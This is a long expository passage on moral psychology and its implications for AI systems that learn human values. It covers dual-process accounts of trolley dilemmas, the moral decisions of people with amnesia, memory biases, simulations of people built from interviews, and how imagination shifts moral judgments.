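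*Shard theory is it true for humans* objects that the theory leaves out top-down influences on learning, which may make people's values less tied to particular contexts. A computational neuroscientist who replied to the paper thinks the theory describes artificial networks well but is importantly wrong about people. A more basic problem for a value learner is that if any contextual influence on decisions is a value, then the warehouse worker's fear of her manager and the smoker's craving are values too. The theory may explain where these influences come from, but not which of them an assistant should serve.

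People may instead get their values mostly from language and culture. On this view, children learn what counts as fair, cruel or loyal from what others say, and praise and blame then attach feelings to those ideas. Innate rewards only loosely constrain the resulting values. This would explain how a conversation can change someone's values. It would also explain why people's opinions on logically unrelated political questions tend to correlate, since feelings may spread between ideas that people constantly hear together. *Tribal value acquisition* notes that beliefs have only minor effects on what people perceive but powerful effects on what they value.

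The main objection is that what people say can differ from what they value. Some people find it hard to say what they value, and anyone can value what a word means in one sense but not in another, so the concept seems to matter more than the word. People may also profess a value mainly because others approve of it. A system that learned from the smoker's words would correctly infer that he wants to stop, but it would make the same inference if he said so only to please his wife.

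### Valuing acts and valuing outcomes

Butlin's worry about multiple systems bears directly on moral decisions. In a standard experiment, researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it elsewhere until it loses interest in food, and then return it to the lever. Under some conditions, the rat still presses the lever.

Model-free evaluation explains the pressing. It values an act by how similar acts turned out in the past, without working out the consequences now. Pressing has always led to food, so it has a high value, and nothing has happened at the lever to lower that value. Under other conditions the full rat does not press, as if it had worked out that pressing would only bring food it does not want. This is model-based evaluation, which predicts an act's consequences and values those. It adapts at once when circumstances change, but it takes far more computation because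 the number of possible futures grows quickly with each step ahead.

Cushman uses this distinction to explain why most people would pull a switch to save five people but would not push a man off a footbridge to do so. Model-based evaluation favours saving the five in both cases. But pushing people has usually turned out badly, on playgrounds and in films, so it has a negative model-free value, while pulling a switch has no such history. This explanation replaces the contrast between emotion and reason in older versions of the dual-process account. Cushman points out that a person needs some motivation to save five lives and must process information to recognise a push, so both kinds of evaluation must involve feeling and thinking.

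His account also predicts that people will think it worse to push someone with their hands than with their buttocks, even if the contact and force are the same, because people usually push with their hands.

Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, offers a similar explanation but adds a third influence, the Pavlovian system. It produces reflex-like reactions, such as freezing when something bad seems likely, and would discourage any action that calls screams and gore to mind. Computational models add up the values the three systems give each act and convert the totals into probabilities of choosing each act. With two options, this conversion is the noisy-choice rule.

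### Evidence from bodies and brains

Cushman, Gray and colleagues, in *Simulating Murder* (2012), asked people to perform violent acts that they knew were harmless. Participants fired a fake gun into the experimenter's face and hit a "leg" with a hammer, though it was really a plastic pipe inside a trouser leg. The researchers measured how much participants' peripheral blood vessels narrowed, which is a sign of aversion. They took the same measurement in people who watched these acts and in people who made nonviolent movements requiring similar effort, and compared the groups.

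Performing the acts narrowed participants' blood vessels significantly more than watching them or making the harmless movements, and watching had no more effect than the harmless movements. Cushman argues that if participants had been reacting to the thought of an injury, those who watched should have reacted too. The result is good evidence of an aversion to the act itself, although part of the reaction might have come from the awkwardness of attacking an experimenter, which neither comparison rules out. In the same research, people whose vessels narrowed more were less willing to endorse harm in a moral dilemma.

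To separate reactions to acts from reactions to outcomes, Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) asked people how upset they would feel about stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, a violent act without a victim, and about seeing a football player break his leg, an injury without an attacker. According to Cushman, those who disliked the violent acts were much more likely to reject harming someone for the greater good in moral dilemmas, even with two years between the two sets of questions. Dislike of the injuries predicted answers to the dilemmas weakly at best. Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, conclude that people condemn harmful acts by others partly because they would hate to perform those acts themselves.

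In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six patients with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that people need for normal social emotions. The patients gave abnormally utilitarian judgments, but Cushman notes that they did so only in dilemmas where the harm is up close and personal, like the footbridge case. Crockett suggests that the region combines model-free and model-based values, and that damage stops the aversion to harm from affecting the final judgment. The sample was very small. According to IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the researchers also warned that answers to hypothetical dilemmas cannot predict how people would act.

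Diseases that gradually destroy the same region produce a similar pattern. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies, 12 of which included people with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, who tend to give utilitarian responses. People with Alzheimer's disease usually keep their aversion to harm even as their reasoning declines, which suggests the aversion does not depend on working through the problem.

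But frontotemporal dementia changes more than aversion. In one of the studies that Capitani and colleagues review, 21 patients judged attempted harm more permissible than 19 healthy people did, and accidental harm less permissible. They seem to have given too little weight to what the person intended. A utilitarian response from such a patient could therefore reflect trouble with reading minds as well as a missing aversion. (Patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for memory, come into the next section.)

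### Objections to the two-system account

A refusal to push does not prove that model-free evaluation produced it. Cushman acknowledges that a reward function can cover acts as well as outcomes, so model-based evaluation can also lead to a refusal. For example, someone might carefully plan her life around never using violence against anyone, and refuse to push for that reason. *An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions* makes the related point that which option people choose reveals little, on its own, about the process that produces the choice.

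The two systems also train each other. Few people have shot anyone, so an aversion to shooting must come from films, warnings or imagination. Crockett describes how imagined consequences can retrain the value of an act without any new experience. Some critics conclude that dividing the mind in two is inaccurate and unhelpful. Cushman replies that America's two political parties also have internal divisions and sometimes cooperate, but nobody could understand American politics without distinguishing them. That is a reasonable defence of the distinction in psychology, but it helps a value learner less, because the learner has to estimate how much each system contributed to a particular choice.

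Greene and Young (2020) argue that moral thinking centres on brain systems that represent the value of acts and outcomes, and that systems for understanding other minds and following abstract rules inform and modify those values. They find no specifically moral brain system. An account with only two kinds of evaluation is therefore incomplete at best.

Even when Cushman and Crockett both explain the same judgment, their explanations can have opposite implications for a value learner. Suppose a switch opens a trapdoor that drops a man onto the track, where his body stops the trolley. People judge this worse than using a switch to send the trolley onto a side track where a man is standing, though in both cases one man dies and nobody is pushed.

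Cushman's explanation is that model-free values can attach to goals as well as to bodily movements. The trapdoor plan requires a person to adopt harming someone as an intermediate goal, and adopting that goal has usually ended badly.

Crockett proposes that people tend to stop thinking a plan through when they reach something horrible. They discount the rescue along with the death in the trapdoor case, where the rescue depends on the death, but give the rescue its full weight in the side-track case, where it does not. Suppose saving five people is worth +5, one death is worth −1, and a person halves the weight of a death and of anything that depends on it. The side track is then worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, and the trapdoor 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.

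If Cushman is right, she has an aversion to using people, which she might well endorse. Crockett's account instead implies that she has failed to give full weight to lives she cares about, in which case she might thank an assistant for pointing it out.

### Fitting one reward function to both kinds of value

Suppose a woman has a learned aversion of −10 to pushing people and none to pulling switches. Her planning gives saving five lives at the cost of one a value of +4 in either case. If she adds the two values and chooses by the noisy-choice rule, with doing nothing worth 0, she behaves as follows:

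| | Learned value of the act | Planned value of the outcome | Total | Chance that she does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −10 | +4 | −6 | 0.25% |
| Pull the switch | 0 | +4 | +4 | 98% |

Suppose a value learner assumes that she cares only about outcomes. It observes her in many versions of the footbridge case, where she almost always refuses, and infers that the outcome with one death is worth 6 less to her than the outcome with five. The switch case has the same two outcomes, so the learner predicts she will pull the switch 0.25% of the time. She actually pulls it 98% of the time. A railway system that acted on her inferred values would let the five people die, although she would have saved them.

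The model still fails when the learner is trained on both kinds of choice. If the data contain equal numbers of each, she intervenes in about 49% of them, so the best single score for the outcome is almost exactly zero. That score implies that she does not care whether one person dies or five, and more data of the same kind would only increase the learner's confidence in it.

A learner that scores acts separately from outcomes can fit both choices, but it cannot recover all the scores without another assumption. The two totals, −6 and +4, show only that her aversion to pushing is 10 points stronger than her aversion to pulling the switch. If pulling the switch scored −2, the same totals would mean that the outcome was worth +6 and pushing −12. Evidence from outside the dilemma, such as her physical reaction to pulling a switch that does nothing, could narrow the possible values.

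Learned values also change how people respond to new circumstances. Suppose the warehouse worker once suffered for reporting a theft, so reporting now has a learned value of −4 for her. The company then opens an anonymous line, and each report through it would be worth +1. If she decided by predicting consequences, she would start to report as soon as she believed the line was anonymous.

Model-free evaluation would change only with experience. If each report moved the learned value a fifth of the way towards what actually happened, the value would rise from −4 to −3 after one report and to −2.2 after two, and would become positive after eight. But she is unlikely to make even the first report, so she may never find out that reporting has become safe. A company might have more success by letting her hear from colleagues who had used the line, because people can also acquire these values by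 watching others and through instruction.

Whether a learned aversion belongs among a person's values is a separate question. An actor who hesitates to stab a colleague with a stage knife is not protecting anyone, and he would probably want an assistant to treat his hesitation as a leftover from situations with real knives. The woman on the footbridge might want to keep her aversion even after learning where it came from. Crockett points out that rules against harmful acts help keep people out of trouble when outcomes are uncertain, as they usually are outside thought experiments. A system could explain the aversion's origin to her and ask whether she wants to keep it, but only if it had kept the −10 separate from the +4.

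## Episodic memory

The warehouse worker who suffered for reporting a theft could retain that experience in two forms. One is a learned value of −4, a single number that records no details of the event. The other is an episodic memory, which includes details such as what the manager said and who avoided her at lunch. Brain damage can destroy memories of events while sparing skills and general knowledge, so episodic memory must depend at least partly on its own system.

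O'Connor and Fowler (2023), in *How Imagination and Memory Shape the Moral Mind*, argue that research on morality has largely overlooked the episodic memory system. Psychologists already accept that many processes contribute to moral decisions. An earlier version of the review, *Episodic Inputs to Moral Cognition* (Gaesser and Fowler, 2020), mentions theory of mind as one of them. The ability to remember or imagine a specific moment also influences much of thought and behaviour, and experiments have begun to show that it affects moral decisions. For example, people who remember or imagine helping someone become more willing to help. O'Connor and Fowler conclude that a comprehensive model of moral cognition must include the episodic memory system, both as a direct influence and through its interactions with other processes.

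An AI system that learns human values can leave out some processes that a psychologist would include. Studying people with amnesia can test how much episodic memory matters. If moral decisions depend on it, people who have lost it should decide differently from those with intact memory.

### Moral decisions in people with amnesia

*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) compared five men with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, with eleven healthy men of similar age and intelligence. An autoimmune illness had left the patients' hippocampus 17% smaller on the left and 12% smaller on the right than in healthy men. When describing their past, the patients gave as many general facts as healthy people but fewer details about particular events, an average of 33 compared with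 51. Their reasoning, language and mood were normal.

Each participant read 50 short stories that ended in a question beginning "Would you". Eighteen had no moral content, such as a choice between harvesting ten bushels of turnips and harvesting twenty. Eleven were impersonal, such as keeping the cash from a lost wallet. Eight described personal harm that almost nobody accepts, such as leaving an injured man by the road to protect a car's leather seats. The other 13 were high-conflict dilemmas, most of which asked whether to kill one person to save several. In one, a submarine captain can save his crew's oxygen only by shooting a sailor who is already dying.

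| Type of story | Patients who said yes | Controls who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| Impersonal | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Personal, low conflict | 0% | 2.7% |
| Personal, high conflict | 33.8% | 65.0% |

The patients evidently followed the stories, because they answered three of the four types of story much as the controls did. In the high-conflict dilemmas, they accepted the harm about half as often as the controls. Patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage, described in the previous section, accept it more often than controls do.

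McCormick and colleagues also measured skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, and asked participants afterwards how they had decided. The high-conflict dilemmas aroused the patients more than the controls. Most patients said they had followed a gut feeling against harming anyone and had not pictured the scenes in any special detail. Controls said they had also recoiled at first, but had then thought about the lives they would save. They commonly reported picturing the scenes vividly. The researchers suggest that picturing the rescue helps healthy people get past their first reaction, and that the patients could not get past theirs.

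The skin conductance results support this explanation less than they seem to, because the patients were also more aroused than the comparison group by the non-moral stories. On the study's scale, the gap between the groups was 0.54 for non-moral stories and 0.69 for high-conflict ones, and it did not vary significantly with the type of story. The researchers argue that the task must have caused the arousal, since patients of this kind usually have normal bodily responses. But relatives described the men as more easily overwhelmed since their illness, and someone who finds the whole test stressful may become more cautious when the questions get hard.

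The interviews have a different weakness. People with amnesia were asked to explain decisions they had made over about 25 minutes of stories, many of which they may have forgotten.

The controls also developed policies as they went along, such as accepting the harm if the victim was dying anyway or if the person deciding was a leader responsible for the others. The patients reported no such policies and judged each story separately. A failure to imagine the scene might explain this, but so could their inability to remember how they had answered the last few dilemmas, and the results do not rule out that second explanation.

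### Conflicting results

Craver and Keven (2016), in *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia*, tested a group of people with amnesia that included K.C., a Canadian who, after a motorcycle accident at 30, could not recall a single event from his life. Gao, Keith and colleagues (2020), in *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory*, report that he gave strongly utilitarian answers and explained every time that the good of the many outweighs the good of the few. The other patients' answers were less extreme, and one patient leaned toward non-utilitarian answers.

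K.C.'s answers fit an older hypothesis that people protect the single victim when they can vividly imagine themselves in the scene. If so, losing the ability to imagine should make people more utilitarian. McCormick and colleagues use the same loss to explain why their patients became less utilitarian. Neither result gives much support to a theory that can explain both, at least until someone uses it to predict the direction in advance.

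Differences in brain damage may explain the conflict. After K.C. died in 2014, Gao and colleagues found that his right hippocampus was 91% smaller than normal and his left 83% smaller, a far greater loss than in McCormick's patients. He also had small lesions in the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the region where damage makes people more utilitarian. Gao and colleagues think the damage may be the simplest explanation, but they also mention that the wording of the questions may have mattered, or that K.C. may always have been inclined to answer this way.

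McCormick and colleagues favour the question's wording as the explanation. Craver's group had asked what was morally acceptable, which may provoke a more detached answer than "would you do it?" Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane (2021), in *Episodic processes in moral decisions*, tested something close to this by asking about the acceptability of a harmful act in both personal and abstract terms. The framing made no difference to patients or controls. Under both framings, the patients were less willing than controls to accept the harm and rated the acts as more emotionally intense, apart from one patient whose damage extended into the amygdala on both sides. So asking about acceptability does not by itself remove the effect.

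The results from Verfaellie and colleagues are the best support for McCormick's main finding, but they weaken the explanation based on simulation. Verfaellie and colleagues had predicted a deficit only under personal framing, because they expected people to simulate the event only then. They still conclude that simulation is necessary for evaluating an action's consequences. Their results are compatible with that conclusion, but the prediction that would have tested it failed.

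A larger study, *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff's syndrome* (Oudman, van Stigt Thans and colleagues, 2020), found almost no difference in decisions between 20 healthy people and 20 people with Korsakoff's, a severe memory disorder caused by vitamin B1 deficiency and alcoholism. In dilemmas where most people accept the harm, the patients accepted it 65% of the time and the controls 66%. In dilemmas where most people refuse, both groups refused 74% of the time. With 20 people in each group, a gap as large as McCormick's would probably have shown up.

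The patients did give different reasons, appealing more often to punishment or personal benefit and less often to principles. But Korsakoff's syndrome also impairs planning and self-control, and earlier studies had linked alcohol problems to more utilitarian answers. That tendency could have cancelled out an opposite effect of amnesia.

### What a handful of patients can show

The gap of 31 percentage points that McCormick found is unlikely to be due to chance, but individuals varied so much that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to 50 points. The effect could therefore be modest or very large. The five patients were also all men with the same illness, and nobody had tested them before they became ill.

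People do not need episodic memory to have moral values or to act on them in ordinary life, and a single patient is enough to show this. K.C. could not relive any event from his past, yet he judged dilemmas consistently and gave a principle for his answers. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) describes Henry Molaison, the most famous amnesic patient, who lost much of both hippocampi to surgery in 1953. The scientist who studied him for decades found him altruistic, with high standards of right and wrong.

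That leaves open how much healthy people use episodic memory, since people who lose it may learn to compensate in other ways. On balance, the evidence suggests that hippocampal damage makes people more reluctant to accept direct harm, provided the frontal lobes and amygdala are intact. It is much less clear whether memory loss is the reason.

### Remembering or constructing scenes

The 2018 review favours a different explanation, that the hippocampus builds coherent scenes in the mind, whether remembered or invented. Patients with hippocampal damage struggle to imagine an ordinary fictitious scene, even when they don't have to place it in the past or future. They can see what is wrong with a picture of an elephant with butterfly ears, but they have trouble seeing what is wrong with an endless staircase, where the flaw shows only when the viewer works out how the parts fit together. Other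 researchers maintain that the hippocampus serves memory alone. K.C.'s difficulty may have been broader, since he could not supply the details of fairy tales and Bible stories he had once known well.

The moral dilemmas gave participants every fact they needed, so the patients more plausibly had trouble imagining scenes than recalling their own lives. In 2016, McCormick and colleagues proposed a good way to test this, which is to present the dilemmas as pictures that stay in view. If patients then answered as controls do, their difficulty was probably with imagining the scenes. It also matters whether people construct scenes without being told to, as the controls apparently did. Race, Logan and colleagues (2025) call the role of the hippocampus in such spontaneous imagining an important open question in *Does the hippocampus contribute to the online construction of mental simulations?*

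Experiments on patience show that a process can change a choice without being necessary for it. K.C. and other patients with hippocampal damage were about as willing as healthy people to wait for a larger sum of money. But when researchers first asked participants to imagine a specific use for the money, such as spending $42 at a theatre in two months, healthy people became more willing to wait and the patients did not.

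A value learner that ignored this process would infer different discount rates from the same healthy person, depending on whether something had prompted her to picture the future. Skalse and Abate showed that even a small mistake about discounting can badly distort the inferred rewards.

If scene construction is the important process, a learner needs information about what a person pictures, which the next section covers. If people also decide by consulting their memories, the learner needs some information about their past and which parts of it they recall.

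### What people remember about right and wrong

People's memories of their own conduct are a biased sample. Stanley and De Brigard (2019) describe two ways memory helps people believe they are good despite behaving badly fairly often. People tend to forget the details of their wrongdoing but not of their good deeds. When they do remember a wrong, they attribute it to a former self and believe they have improved since.

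Some of the evidence for forgetting calls for caution. Stanley and De Brigard rely partly on two papers co-authored by Francesca Gino. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 after an investigation found that she had committed research misconduct in other work. She denies committing misconduct. Studies by other researchers have found similar forgetting. Shoppers were more likely to forget that a product involved child labour than to forget other facts about it, and people forgot details of others' unfair behaviour when they had benefited from it.

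The evidence for the "former self" is more direct. Stanley and colleagues found that people judged their own distant wrongs to be worse than their recent ones, but did not judge other people's wrongs this way. This suggests a motive to see themselves as improving, though some of them may really have improved.

*Morality across time* (Messina, Cardenas-Egúsquiza and Berntsen, 2026) compared remembered events with imagined future ones. In the first study, 494 people described four of each without being asked to think about morality, and two raters coded the descriptions for themes such as care, fairness and loyalty. The second study prompted the events with cue words such as "hammer" and "city", and the third sampled events that came to mind spontaneously in daily life.

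| | Memories with moral content | Future events with moral content |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: prompted by dates | 21.7% | 15.0% |
| Study 2: prompted by words | 21.8% | 16.4% |
| Study 3: spontaneous | 22.8% | 14.8% |

The difference is consistent across three quite different methods. In the first two studies, imagined future events were also more virtuous than remembered ones. In the second, 93% of imagined moral events were morally right, compared with 61% of moral memories. Among spontaneous moral events, the figure was 71% for both.

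In the first study, only about 11 of 1,934 memories and one of 1,927 future events described a wrong committed by the participant. People may well remember more than they will tell a researcher in one sentence, but the effect on a value learner is similar because it has only what they report. If a system asked the warehouse workers about their plans, they would say less about morality than if it asked about their past, and in either case they would say little about the times they had stolen something themselves.

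None of this shows that people use these memories when they decide. To show that, researchers have to connect a particular memory to a particular choice.

### Deciding from remembered cases

In sampling models of choice, a person values an option by thinking of a few similar past cases and averaging how they turned out:

value of an option = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ) / k

Here k is the number of cases that come to mind, and each u is how much the person values the outcome in one case. Some versions give more weight to cases that closely resemble the present one. Model-free evaluation also relies on the past but keeps only a running total, so reminding the person of an old case should make no difference.

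Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues tested this in *Reminders of past choices bias choices for reward in humans* (2017), using small bets with no moral content. A model that sampled individual past outcomes fitted people's choices better than one that used a running average. When the researchers then reminded participants of a particular earlier gamble, what they had chosen and how much it had paid strongly influenced their next choice.

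Murty (2016) extended research on memory and choice to a social setting, the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another. The results suggest that people form stronger memories of being treated unfairly. Together with the findings on forgetting, this makes it plausible that a person can recall plenty of wrongs that others did to her but rather few that she did herself.

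Suppose two warehouse workers have identical values. Each values an investigation at 2, retaliation at −4 and silence at 0. Both have heard about the same ten reports of theft, seven of which led to an investigation and three to retaliation. Averaged over all ten, reporting is worth 0.2. But each worker thinks of only three cases. The first used to sit beside a colleague who suffered retaliation, and such cases come to her easily. The noisy-choice rule then gives these results:

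| | Cases considered | Value of reporting | Chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First worker | 2 retaliations, 1 investigation | −2 | 12% |
| Second worker | 3 investigations | +2 | 88% |
| Either worker, with a full list | 3 retaliations, 7 investigations | +0.2 | 55% |

A learner that doesn't model memory would infer, after observing enough similar choices, that the first worker prefers silence by 2 points and the second prefers reporting by 2. An assistant that relied on these estimates would help the first keep quiet and the second report, and would tell both that it was respecting their values. It would also expect nothing to change if the company published the outcomes of all ten reports, but both workers would move to 55%.

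Memory does not always mislead a learner in this way. Suppose a worker recalls three of the ten cases at random each time. She then reports 54% of the time, so the learner infers that reporting is worth about 0.16 to her, which is close to the correct 0.2. The estimate is close because random recall behaves almost like the random error that the noisy-choice rule already allows for.

Recall causes trouble when it is consistently skewed. If each retaliation weighs three times as much in her memory as each investigation, reporting seems worth (7 × 2 − 9 × 4) / 16, or about −1.4, and she reports only 20% of the time. So a learner can safely ignore ordinary gaps in memory, but not a lasting bias towards one kind of case.

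The tilt may not be a mistake. The first worker may think of her colleague's treatment so often because she cared about him, so her memory may partly reflect her values. Showing both workers the full list would help distinguish a difference in memory from a difference in values. If they then chose alike, they probably differed before because of what came to mind. If the first still refused, she might value her safety more than the second does, or she might not believe the list. As with the anonymous line, this test assumes that the list changes what she thinks about but not what she wants.

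### AI systems with a personal past

Standard reward models have no counterpart to these memories, because their training data usually include no record of what people have lived through.

*Generative Agents* (2023), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, describes an early system with a rule for which memories come to mind. A language model ran 25 characters in a simulated town, and the program kept a written list of each character's experiences. Before a character acted, the program retrieved the entries that scored highest on a combination of how recent they were, how important the model had rated them and how relevant they were to the situation. The researchers designed this rule to make the characters believable, and none of the memories came from real people.

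A year later, in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from interviews with real people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions, and a language model then used each transcript to answer questions as that person. The agents matched 69% of people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. People matched 81% of their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the agents did 85% as well as the people themselves. Agents given only basic demographic facts did 71% as well.

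Memories of particular events may not have contributed much to this. When the researchers replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, the score fell only from 85% to 83%, and when they deleted four-fifths of each interview, it was still 79%. General information about the person, such as her job, faith and opinions, probably helped more. K.C. kept much of this kind of knowledge about himself after losing all his memories of particular events.

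The agents were worse at predicting moral behaviour. The researchers did not test sacrificial dilemmas. The closest test was a set of economic games, including the dictator game, in which players could share money, trust each other or cheat. The agents' choices correlated with people's choices only about 66% as strongly as people's own choices did when they repeated the games. The two-hour life-story interviews helped to predict what people would say about society, but gave no significant advantage over demographic facts in predicting how they would play.

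*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Toubia and colleagues, 2025) later ran 19 studies on people and on simulations of them built from detailed personal data. The simulations reproduced individual answers with 75% accuracy, but so did simulations based on demographics alone. The correlation between a person's answers and the simulation's was only about 0.2, although personal detail did improve it. The simulations did better on social and personality questions than on political ones, which is discouraging for predicting answers on contested moral issues.

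An agent that reads a whole transcript before each answer is like a worker who has the full list of ten reports. Unlike the first worker, it has no particular reason to focus on the two retaliations. The transcript also omits whatever the person forgot or preferred not to mention. A retrieval rule like the one in the simulated town could add the missing step of selective recall if developers fitted it to a real person, for instance by comparing her choices before and after reminding her of a particular case.

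## Imagination and counterfactual thought

The patients in the previous section had trouble imagining scenes as well as recalling them. In people who can imagine scenes, such as the warehouse worker, imagination can enter a moral decision in three ways. She might picture herself phoning the reporting line. She might picture different facts, in which her colleague takes the stock because the company owes him wages. She also has to think of reporting him at all, out of the many things she could do that afternoon. Experiments suggest that each of these can change what she says or does, even though none gives her new information.

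### Picturing an act of help

Episodic simulation is imagining a particular event in detail. In *Episodic simulation and episodic memory can increase intentions to help others*, Gaesser and Schacter (2014) had people read about somebody's plight and then either imagine helping that person or remember a related occasion when they had helped someone. In the control tasks, participants judged the style of the story or visualised comments about how people could help. Imagining and remembering both increased participants' stated willingness to help. The effect was very large, at 1.32 standard deviations, but was measured in only 15 people. The vividness of the scene seemed to matter more than how moved people felt or how far they took the other person's perspective.

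People can say they would help without giving anything up, so *Moral imagination* (Gaesser, Keeler and Young, 2018) added real money to the last of its three experiments. Participants read one-line stories, such as one about someone who had lost their keys, and spent a minute on a task. In one task they pictured themselves helping in a familiar place, such as a room in a museum they had visited. In another they pictured themselves helping somewhere unfamiliar, such as a part of the Grand Canyon they had never seen. In the control task they guessed the story's media source from its style.

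The researchers varied the place because a familiar setting makes a scene more vivid without making anyone's need greater. In the first two experiments, with 30 people in a laboratory and 103 online, they measured only stated willingness to help. It was lowest in the control task, higher with the unfamiliar place, and highest with the familiar one. In the money experiment, 100 people could also give away any part of $1.50. One randomly chosen decision counted, and the money went to charities that help people with similar troubles.

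| Task before answering | Stated willingness (0–100) | Amount given (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed the story's source | 50.8 | 46.8 |
| Pictured helping in an unfamiliar place | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| Pictured helping in a familiar place | 85.3 | 65.8 |

Compared with the control task, picturing help in a familiar place raised stated willingness by 35 points but giving by only 19, or about 29 cents. Those effects are about 1.2 and 0.7 standard deviations of the change across people. Vividness had a correlation of 0.61 with stated willingness for familiar places, but its correlation with the amount given was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. So imagination seems to affect real generosity, but a system trained on people's statements would overestimate how much.

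Part of the effect could come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find, since asking people to picture themselves helping is a fairly strong hint. The control task also steered people away from thinking about help. The comparison between the two places is less affected by these problems, because participants pictured themselves helping in both. In that comparison, the difference in giving shrinks to 7 points, or 11 cents.

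In *A role for the medial temporal lobe subsystem in guiding prosociality*, Gaesser, Hirschfeld-Kroen and colleagues (2019) used a better control and looked for the brain systems responsible. They scanned 18 people who read 40 stories, including one about a passenger facing harassment on the subway. In a control task, participants visualised website comments about how to help, so they thought about help and formed a mental image without picturing a particular event. Willingness to help averaged 5.47 out of 7 after people imagined or remembered helping and 4.53 after the control tasks, an effect of 0.51 standard deviations. Remembering helping increased willingness as much as imagining it did.

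Unexpectedly, the scans showed that when people imagined or remembered helping, less activity in the hippocampus went with more willingness to help. The researchers suggest that people are more willing to help when the scene comes to mind easily. Participants' own ratings of difficulty fit this explanation, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the data.

Activity in the right temporoparietal junction, which people use to think about other minds, followed a similar pattern. To test whether the junction mattered, the researchers disrupted it with magnetic pulses in 19 other people and, in a separate session, stimulated a nearby control site. Participants who had imagined helping were still more willing to help (5.59 against 4.38, or 0.77 standard deviations), and disrupting the junction had no detectable effect on this difference. The researchers conclude that the effect of imagining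 may not depend on the junction. But the pulses reduced perspective-taking only in the control task. People who were imagining helping still considered the other person's thoughts and feelings about as much as before, so perspective-taking could still explain their willingness. Neither experiment measured real giving.

A separate laboratory found the same rise in stated willingness. Ryan, Smitko and Campbell (2023), in *Effect of situation similarity on younger and older adults' episodic simulation*, tested 83 younger and 91 older adults with problems that one age group knew better, such as an unflattering photo online or too little saved for retirement. People said they were more willing to help when they had imagined helping, and also when the problem resembled one they had experienced. Vividness and perspective-taking both seemed to link past experience to willingness in younger adults,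 but only perspective-taking did in older adults. The rise in stated willingness is therefore better established than any explanation of it.

Imagining an option may make people more likely to choose it, whether or not it is kind. *Imagine Before You Decide* (2025) reports six studies in which people tended to choose whichever option they had pictured. In one, adults facing a personal decision were more likely to take the options they had pictured more during the week before, though they may have pictured those options because they already preferred them. In other studies, researchers told people which option to imagine, and this caused a small but significant shift towards it, including in students' real choices of snacks and adults' real choices of videos. In the laboratory versions, people had liked the options equally at the start. The paper warns that picturing a bad option could make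 people choose that too. A worker who keeps picturing how easily she could take a box home might become slightly more likely to take one.

### Imagining an excuse

People can also change their judgment of a past act by imagining facts that would excuse it. Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, describes experiments in which people rated the acceptability of acts on a scale from 0 to 100. In one example, an airline passenger who does not want to sit next to a Muslim man tells the stewardess to move the man to another seat. People first rated such acts at about 5 to 10. After completing the sentence "it would be morally acceptable if…", they rated them at about 45 to 50.

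In the first experiment in *Cognitive processes in imaginative moral shifts* (Tepe and Byrne, 2022), 186 people in Britain and the United States either imagined excusing circumstances for each act or wrote a short title for it. Ratings rose sharply among those who imagined excuses but hardly changed among those who wrote titles, so rating the acts twice was not enough to cause the shift. People who had only 20 seconds to read the act and jot down an excuse changed their ratings as much as people with unlimited time.

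Most excuses took one of two forms. Some changed the facts so that the act was no longer discrimination, for example by supposing the man had been rude. Others accepted that the act was wrong but gave it a competing purpose, such as protecting passengers from someone's threatening behavior. Few participants refused to imagine an excuse, and few imagined a society with different moral rules.

These results may mean that people became more tolerant of the original act, or that they were judging a different act. Someone could think that moving a man because of his religion is wrong but that moving a man who threatens people may be fine, and so give both ratings without changing her mind. Byrne remarks that participants seemed to interpret the situation as quite a different one. The instructions in the first four experiments practically required this, because they asked for a new rating "given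 the circumstances you have just written."

Another result from those experiments fits the second reading. Some of the 355 Turkish students in one experiment imagined an excuse without time pressure, then wrote another in 20 seconds. Their ratings rose after the first excuse and fell partway back after the second. A real change of view should have survived the hurried attempt, but ratings would fall if students were judging the case as they had just described it and the hurried description was less convincing. Tepe and Byrne call this result unexpected and say it needs more study.

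Their last experiment tested the two readings more directly. After 120 students had imagined an excuse, the researchers repeated the original description and simply asked them to judge the behaviour again. Ratings still rose, but the shift accounted for 34% of the relevant variation in ratings, compared with 55% to 75% in the earlier experiments that also took three ratings from each person. The old wording probably explains part of the original effect, though the experiments also differed in other ways. The last experiment had no group that wrote titles, so it cannot rule out that some students raised their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it.

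A third possibility is that people judge the original act by the same values but change their beliefs about it. The description omits the man's reason for objecting to his neighbour. Suppose someone would rate the act at 5 if the reason was religion and at 90 if the neighbour had threatened people. If she thinks there is a 5% chance of a threat, her average rating is about 9. If picturing the threat makes her treat the two explanations as equally likely, the average rises to 47.5, which is almost exactly where Byrne's participants ended up. Such a change is plausible, because earlier research that Gaesser and colleagues cite found that vividly imagining an event makes it seem more likely. It would also be a mistake, since nobody had given her evidence of a threat.

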